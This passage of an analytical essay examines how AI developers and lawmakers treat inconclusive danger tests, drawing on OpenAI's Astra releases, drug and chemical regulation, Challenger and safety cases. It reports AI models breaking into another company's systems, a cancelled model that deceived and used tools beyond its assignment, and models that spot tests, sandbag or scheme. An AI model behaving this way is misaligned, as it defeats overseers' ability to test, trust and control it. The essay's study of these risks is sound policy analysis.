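| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | May meet Critical | The largest planned training run, and many smaller jobs awaiting secure systems |
| 28 August | No new finding | Some smaller experimental runs (the large run restarted) |
| 1 September | Meets Critical | The most advanced cybersecurity functions, except for a group of testers |

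The inconclusive result restricted work inside the company before any customer had the model. This makes sense at the Critical level, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous while its developer is still training and testing it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release.

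Some of the slowdown had another cause. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks and keeping certain larger runs on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay it would have accepted if "cannot rule out" had been the only reason.

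OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a fail-closed rule for training itself. If the monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Pausing a training run wastes time and money but does little other harm, so it is a good fallback.

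By September, OpenAI had demonstrations as well as test scores. Working with experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser, escaped its sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Strictly, the definition requires success against "many" such systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. But wrongly rating the model Critical would have done little damage, since the safeguards were already in place.

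OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after this finding and 27 days after the inconclusive one. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. Confirming the danger didn't stop the release, because the decision now depended on the safeguards.

OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its tests of attempts to bypass the model's training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection are meant to catch what the model lets through. But the announcement doesn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so readers can't check whether the improvement was enough.

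OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear related to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's admission that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and repairing weaknesses in their own systems. Attackers who use other tools benefit from those unrepaired weaknesses, so a false positive here can make people less safe.

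The episode is relevant to Anthropic's argument about competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need one. A leading developer could therefore slow down alone and still release its model within a month. But this pause was short, and OpenAI knew what it had to build before it could resume, so the episode is little evidence of how a company would fare if it had to wait for safeguards that nobody yet knows how to make.

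### A clear failure

OpenAI's next model is an example of a failed test. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within the scope it had been given and whether it reported its actions truthfully. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking permission.

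OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its "Critical" label was more alarming than the label of its cancelled successor. "Critical" describes what a model could do if somebody misused it or if it misbehaved, and safeguards can reduce both risks. The cancelled model had failed tests of whether it would misbehave, so one of those safeguards was faulty. OpenAI could also reach a verdict more easily because it was comparing the cancelled model with one it had already judged fit to release. As in a non-inferiority trial, this comparison avoids an absolute standard, so OpenAI didn't have to decide how much deception is acceptable. It also carries the same risk that standards can slip a long way over several releases if each model may be slightly worse than the last.

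### When the tests lose their meaning

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. If nearly every new model passes a biology exam, whether or not it could help a terrorist, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's opinion. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Replacing a test like this works for a while, but the developer has to keep doing it and work out what a given score means on each new version.

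Saturation shows up in the scores, but weak elicitation, which means failing to bring out what a model can do, makes a dangerous model look safe. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low, but retries alone can make a large difference. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts will usually fail a single trial, yet it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and an attacker can easily try 20 times. A low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold only if the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would.

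Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in use. OpenAI built a baited test to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is better behaved, as OpenAI concludes, or that it is better at spotting bait.

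Outside evaluators have declined to draw conclusions when a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025 and saw little deception. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo said it could not rule out that this partly explained the good result. To investigate, Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test, and in some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often. Anthropic still released the model, under ASL-3, based on its overall assessment.

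Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model commented so often on being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to Anthropic's system card, the two companies agreed that Apollo would give no formal assessment, and readers should not take the lack of an assessment as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and published its sabotage report five days later.

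Anthropic therefore failed open on the question Apollo had tried to answer. That isn't necessarily reckless, since Anthropic had its own evidence from other tests. But an outside check is valuable because the developer doesn't control it, and more internal testing can't provide that independence. Developers could avoid having to decide whether to release a model after an inconclusive test by giving evaluators more time. If a test needs weeks and the release date leaves only days, the result will be inconclusive.

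A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested distorts capability tests less than tests of behaviour. A model that notices a test can deliberately do badly and be wrongly rated below the threshold, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. Doubts about whether a model recognised the test therefore undermine reassuring results much more than worrying ones. In its current policy, Anthropic anticipates that models will take over much of the research behind risk assessments, and says developers would then have to consider whether the models had manipulated the evidence.

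### Saying beforehand what would rule danger out

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that the companies' reports on danger tests mostly do not support their claims. The companies often reported that their models did very well on biology or hacking tests, then concluded without explanation that the models were not too dangerous. He also said that the companies often tested too weakly to bring out what the models could do, and published too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

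The criticism is strongest for verdicts of "ruled out". A high score on an exam can't support such a verdict, so the developer must be relying on something else, such as an expert's opinion that the exam doesn't test the hard part of the work. That opinion may be correct, but readers can't assess it unless the developer states it. Verdicts of "cannot rule out" need much less evidence, and the results published for Claude Opus 4 and Astra supported them reasonably well.

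Stating beforehand which result would be decisive would make it harder for developers to dismiss a test after seeing the score. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to say which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they recorded this in advance. A developer who has written that a score below 30% rules out the model having reached the danger threshold can't easily call the test unimportant when the model scores 45%.

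Writing down the threshold also lets a developer check whether the test could be conclusive. Suppose a developer considers a model safe enough if it raises amateurs' chance of completing a laboratory task by less than ten percentage points, and a quarter of amateurs succeed without it. With 20 people in each group, the upper 95% confidence bound on the increase would be almost 23 points even if both groups did equally well. The trial could rule out a ten-point increase only if the people using the model did much worse than the others. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out when the model gives no help at all, the developer would need about 230 people in each group. A developer who does this calculation before the trial can pay for the larger one or plan for an inconclusive result.

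Anthropic's first policy took a similar approach, relying on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic switched to requiring "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from" its thresholds. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons not to write a test into a policy that will last for years, but they don't apply to writing down the decisive result a week before running the test, because the developer can still choose the best test available.

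Developers can also change the wording of a threshold as models approach it. Anthropic revised its definition for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company explains that the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration, and it publishes a log of changes. Still, changing a definition between tests can turn an inconclusive result into a pass without new evidence about the model. A developer could guard against this by reporting the verdict under both the old and new wordings.

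Results can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) keeps a log of corrections in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, it corrected a set of health scores that had come from a misconfigured test and added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Publishing corrections is good practice. It lets outsiders check whether a conclusion still follows from the revised numbers, but only if the developer has said which numbers the conclusion depended on.

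## Rules that put the burden of proof on the developer

The AI companies in the previous section wrote their own rules for inconclusive tests and could rewrite them. Governments have long imposed such rules on the makers of drugs and chemicals, and some have started to write them for AI. The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, so if the developer bears it, an inconclusive result holds back the release.

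A workable rule must specify who has to prove what, to what standard, and to whom, and what happens in the meantime. An American drug company, for example, must show the FDA through well-controlled trials that its drug works for a stated condition, and it can't sell the drug until the FDA agrees. If a rule omits one of these details, the others may have little effect. For instance, if the developer is the only judge of its own evidence, it will usually decide that it has met the standard.

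The burden of proof matters most when the standard is high. Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a model is safe enough. If the developer has to show this with 95% certainty, it can't release the model. If a regulator has to show with 95% certainty that the model is *not* safe enough, the developer can release it. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for every probability between 5% and 95%. In most civil courts, the standard is "more likely than not". The developer could then release the model under either rule, and the burden would matter only if the probability were exactly 50%.

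### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty about serious environmental damage "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This allows a regulator to act on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

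The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, set out a strong form of the precautionary principle. It put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that may threaten health or the environment.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It bans anything that might do serious harm until someone has proved it safe. That rules out nuclear power, but it also rules out giving up nuclear power, which may mean burning more coal and so doing serious harm too. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to see the dangers of a new technology more clearly than the benefits they lose without it.

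The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the principle must say how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence of it is enough, and what precaution follows. Under his consistency test, a precaution is acceptable only if the same version, with the same standard of evidence, wouldn't forbid it. If several precautions pass, the cheaper ones are preferable. For example, if a known mechanism suggests that a chemical could cause mass poisoning, and nobody can describe a comparable danger from its substitute, the principle recommends the substitute and doesn't forbid it.

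Steel's reply to Sunstein's objection succeeds when one side can describe a credible catastrophe and the other can point only to ordinary losses. It is less decisive for AI, where both sides describe catastrophes. Some people fear that if one company paused alone, a less careful rival would take the lead. If that fear meets the same standard of evidence as the fear of the model, the consistency test rules out pausing alone. It may still permit a pause that also binds the rival.

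### Drugs before and after 1962

A 1938 US law required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so a drug could go on sale without the FDA ever finding it safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still returning it when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects.

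Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, and they came from samples the company had given to doctors. West Germany had several thousand cases. The United States had about four times as many births, so selling the drug freely there could have harmed more than 10,000 children.

Congress responded in 1962 by reversing the default, so that companies could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. They also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The FDA then reviewed the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed since 1938 on safety evidence alone. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Companies could generally keep selling these older drugs during the review, so a lack of evidence that a drug worked kept only new drugs off the market.

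Economists soon tried to estimate the harm from delay. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half. He estimated that the net harm to consumers was about the same as that of a 5–10% tax on their medicines. Dale Gieringer estimated in 1985 that delays were causing between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the FDA's extra caution compared with foreign regulators was preventing 5,000 to 10,000 casualties.

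The foreign regulators in Gieringer's comparison also demanded evidence, so it doesn't show that America would have done better with no burden of proof. Estimates of lives lost to delay also assume that the delayed drug was good. According to one well-known estimate, practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors later found that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

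Some of the delay came from slow review rather than the standard of proof. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had led to the loss of at most 56,000. An AI regulator could likewise reduce the harm from a strict rule by hiring enough reviewers to decide quickly.

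The thalidomide case supports requiring companies to prove that their drugs are safe. It has little bearing on the requirement for evidence of effectiveness, which came afterwards.

### "No data, no market"

The EU tried a similar reversal for chemicals. About 100,000 substances were on the European market before 1981, and companies could keep selling most of them without new tests unless the authorities found a reason to demand some. The REACH regulation has been in force since 2007, and its Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". The regulation requires anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with data on its hazards.

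Companies registered more than 20,000 substances, but many of the files were poor. In 2015 German authorities published a screening of about 1,800 files on substances made or imported in the largest quantities. Of these files, 58% failed at least one requirement they examined. For most of the rest the screening was inconclusive, often because the company had inferred a chemical's effects from data on a similar one. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the files it checked in detail. It had picked files that looked likely to have gaps, so the share among all files was probably lower.

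At first the agency checked mainly that a company had filled in the required fields, and a company that had done so could start selling. The law required the agency to examine only 5% of files closely, a share that later rose to 20%. When it found a gap, it asked for more data, and sales usually continued for the years this took. In practice, selling was allowed by default, and the authorities again had to show that something was wrong to stop it. REACH still produced far more public data on chemicals than Europe had before, but companies were rarely blocked from selling, despite the rule's name.

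An AI law could fail in the same way if developers had to file a safety document before release and nobody had to read it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The burden of proof can also shift during a discussion. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the boosters' joints. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was far below that. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

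Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that he and his colleagues had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said this reversed the normal review, in which engineers had to show that the shuttle was ready. He couldn't quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

Better analysis would have helped. The commission found that looking only at the flights with O-ring damage showed no clear link to temperature, but that adding the undamaged flights did. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage is

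$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10{,}626},$$

or about 1 in 300. Under the normal rule, though, nobody would have needed this calculation. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so nobody could show that the joints would hold, and the launch should have waited for warmer weather. A day's delay was a cheap and safe fallback.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the officials were applying NASA's usual demand that technical arguments rest on numbers, not knowingly gambling. If she is right, a demand for hard data can shift the burden of proof without anyone intending it. Such a demand favours launching when a launch is already scheduled, even though it sounds neutral.

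*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* report republished by The Straits Times, describes a partial parallel. Two employees warned executives about security months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The warnings concerned general weaknesses rather than a single launch, so the parallel is mainly the schedule pressure.

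### Safety cases

Oil platforms and nuclear plants have no standard trial like the ones drug companies run. In such industries, the operator often has to write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain extended the requirement to offshore platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must get the regulator to accept the case before the platform starts work.

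In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might be wrong even if the evidence is accurate.

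The safety case's author can sometimes answer a defeater with a new test, or avoid it by making a narrower claim or adding a safeguard, but some doubts remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that in a safety-critical system somebody must assess, communicate and accept the risk from each remaining doubt. If nobody has assessed a doubt, the case is incomplete.

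For example, suppose a model may have deliberately done badly on its danger tests, and that if it did, there is a 1% chance of severe harm. If the chance that it did so is 5%, this adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of severe harm, which a developer with a limit of 0.1% might accept. If the chance could be as high as 50%, it could add 0.5 percentage points, which would break the limit. Not knowing which figure is right is itself a reason to hold the system back.

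### An outside review of a safety case

Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's public argument that one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
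2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They disputed the first step by citing two disasters that needed no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software change sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same, but they show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage. A saboteur would only need to make the change look like a mistake.

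For the second step, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that mattered, that the model lacks the abilities in use. They gave no numbers because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

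DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own and said its case would still hold in the near future, but it hadn't estimated the risk from them or explained why that risk was acceptable. It also hadn't defined "severe harm" or said which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" covered. The reviewers noted that developers also face a problem few industries have, because making the next model more aware of its situation makes it more useful but undermines the developer's own safety case.

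The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether it had used the safety case to decide anything or had published it as research. They praised the company for publishing the argument at all, and attributed the gaps in it to the state of the field. The case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but a regulator applying the reviewers' standards would have had to refuse it.

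A safety case can also give people false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The Haddon-Cave inquiry found that the team that prepared its safety case had treated the job largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The aircraft kept flying even though the team had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", which are both inconclusive results.

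### Safety cases during training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might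 invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause every affected run.

A review is much stricter when any reviewer can veto than when the majority decides. Suppose three reviewers each spot a bad case half the time, independently. At least one of them will veto it 87.5% of the time, while a majority would reject it only 50% of the time. If each also wrongly objects to a good case 10% of the time, vetoes stop 27% of good cases and a majority vote stops 3%. A wrongly paused training run can usually restart, so the extra false objections may be acceptable. But the reviewers probably aren't independent, since they all work for a company that wants the model.

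Developers can keep gathering evidence during a pause. When OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August, it trained and tested at a smaller scale to learn more about the model's alignment before continuing.

### What AI laws require when the evidence is inconclusive

A duty to prove safety blocks a release until someone has shown that it is safe, while a duty to disclose only requires the developer to be truthful about the release. AI laws rely mainly on disclosure, and the clearest exception is a voluntary code in the EU.

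The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another suitable way. A developer who signs the Code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what it may have missed, such as abilities that tests failed to bring out, improvements after testing, and people getting round the safeguards.

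The developer may proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", which makes this a fail-closed rule. A developer whose evidence is inconclusive hasn't determined this, so it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again.

The margin can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. The laboratory trial in the previous section needed about 230 people in each group to rule out a ten-point gain. If the developer keeps a three-point margin, the trial has to rule out a seven-point gain, and each group needs about 470 people.

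The weakness is that the developer writes the criteria, chooses the margin and makes the decision. Before release, it must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, but it doesn't have to wait for approval, though regulators can object later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle, but concludes from it only that developers should consider current trends when they identify risks.

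California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, contains no general ban on releasing a model whose safety is in doubt. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

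A developer can therefore release a model after an inconclusive test if its own framework allows this and it describes the result honestly. If its framework bars release after an inconclusive test, the law makes that promise binding. The developer can withdraw the promise, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law lets a cautious company bind itself, but it also rewards vague frameworks, because a company that promises only to use its judgment can't easily break that promise.

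An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047 came closer to putting the burden of proof on developers. The draft exempted a developer from most duties only if the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or was close to having one. The final version instead barred releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

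New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The agreed version requires incident reports within 72 hours.

Even that ban would not have required developers to prove their models were safe. To punish a developer, the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, and an inconclusive test rarely shows that on its own. A ban on releasing dangerous models differs from a ban on releasing models not shown to be safe exactly when the evidence is inconclusive.

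| Rule | What the developer must show | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962 | The drug is safe and works for a stated use | The FDA | No sale |
| REACH | The required data on hazards | The EU's chemicals agency | Sale usually continues while the agency asks for more |
| EU Code of Practice | Risks are acceptable, with a margin | The developer, with later scrutiny | No release until the developer has reassessed the risks |
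| California's SB 53 | It follows its own framework and reports truthfully | The developer; the state enforces | Whatever the framework says |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The run is safe enough to continue | Senior leaders at OpenAI | Any one of them can stop the run |

Disclosure is still useful because customers, insurers and other governments can respond when a company publishes that it "cannot rule out" a risk. A company that could be penalized for misleading claims also has a reason not to call an inconclusive result a pass. But disclosure protects people only if somebody acts on it before the harm occurs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European rules, which suggests that a company operating in both places may follow one process everywhere. The stricter rule could then have effects beyond its own territory.

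### Proposals for affirmative proof

Some researchers want the law to go further. Akash Wasil and colleagues argued in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they are keeping risks below acceptable limits. In October 2025, a public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, called for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support.

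AI companies have begun to use similar language. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do. He said developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". He wanted the rules to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

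On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind.

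To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The score could help determine when a developer must provide a safety case, but not whether that case is any good. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, makes the same distinction and notes that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. These are needed because a model can become more dangerous by learning to use tools without getting better at predicting text.

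Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It therefore establishes who must prove something and roughly what, but not what standard the proof must meet, who would judge it or how a block would be enforced. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary of 1 December, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening proposal, since requiring a company to demonstrate safeguards before proceeding is the right kind of default. But until somebody outside the company can refuse permission, the proposal would bind OpenAI no more than its existing policy does.

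### Is it a ban?

The strongest objection is that nobody can yet prove a general-purpose model safe, so a duty to prove it amounts to a ban. Verifiers can't handle models of this size, tests can't cover every use, and the best public safety cases have serious gaps. We also learn nothing about a particular model when it fails a check that no model can pass. In the earlier example where 2% of systems were unsafe, blocking them all would be right only if the harm from a bad release were more than 49 times the benefit of a good one.

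Supporters reply that no sensible rule demands certainty. The FDA approves drugs that harm some patients, because it weighs benefits against risks for a stated use. A developer could likewise argue that a model is acceptably safe when it is offered only to vetted customers and runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can monitor it and withdraw it. This is much easier than proving the model safe in general, because the developer has to defend the whole arrangement rather than every possible behaviour of the model. The approach helps least with models that anyone can download and models that might deceive the monitors.

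A rule can also cover only systems above a capability threshold. Most AI systems would then need no safety case, and customers could keep using earlier models while the developer prepared the safety case for a new one. But the objection still applies in full above the threshold, where the benefits may also be greatest.

The history of drug regulation gives only limited support to another reply, that demanding proof would lead companies to develop ways of providing it. Drug companies spent heavily on controlled trials after 1962 because they couldn't sell drugs without them. But medical researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so Congress was demanding a method that already existed. Nobody has an equally trusted way to show that an advanced model won't deceive its developers. REACH shows what may happen when a law demands more proof than companies can or will supply.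 If the regulator isn't prepared to stop sales, companies can end up filing paperwork that proves little.

Some supporters accept the ban. If a system could cause a catastrophe and nobody can make a good argument that it won't, they see no reason to let a company build it. This position is consistent, and it is easier to defend as the possible loss grows. It depends on the ban applying to the other developers who could build the same system, and on the catastrophe being likely enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting.

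The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that requires proof of safety for every use of every model. It is much weaker against a rule that requires a reviewed safety case for a limited release above a stated threshold and lets an outside body block the release. Developers could try to meet such a rule now, though the review of DeepMind's case suggests that many would fail at first. A legislature that adopts one should expect real delays and decide beforehand whether it will enforce the rule when that means delaying a popular product.

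## Clearing a block without weakening the check

A block should be temporary. But once a developer has held a system back, people want it released, and the quickest way is often to tamper with the check. The table lists better ways to clear a block, in rough order of preference.

| Response | When it fits | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the test | It broke, or measured the wrong thing | The fault, how someone found it, and the original result |
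| Gather more evidence of the same kind | The test was sound but too small | Every run, and the stopping rule |
| Use an independent method | More runs would share the same blind spot | Who ran it, and why its mistakes should differ |
| Narrow the use | The evidence covers only some uses | The permitted uses, and what prevents the others |
| Release in stages, with a way back | Only real use can settle the question | What ends each stage, and who can withdraw the system |
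| Grant a time-limited waiver | Waiting would itself do serious harm | The risk accepted, who signed, and when it expires |
| Abandon the release | Nothing else works | What stayed unsettled, for whoever tests the next system |

Repairs, extra runs and independent methods improve the evidence. Narrowing the use or releasing in stages reduces how much the evidence has to show. A waiver does neither, so it ranks near the bottom. If the harm would be both catastrophic and permanent, the developer should skip the waiver and abandon the release.

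A developer should repair the test first, because a broken test provides no evidence either way. But most tests have some flaw, and people look harder for flaws when they dislike the result. The developer should therefore ask whether anyone would have looked for the flaw if the system had passed.

More evidence can also confirm the danger, as it did when OpenAI kept testing Astra after finding that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity.

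Narrowing the use can help a lot for little effort. In the earlier example where 1% of real use fell outside the test, a filter that stopped nine in ten of those cases would cut the bound on the failure rate from about 1.1% to about 0.2%.

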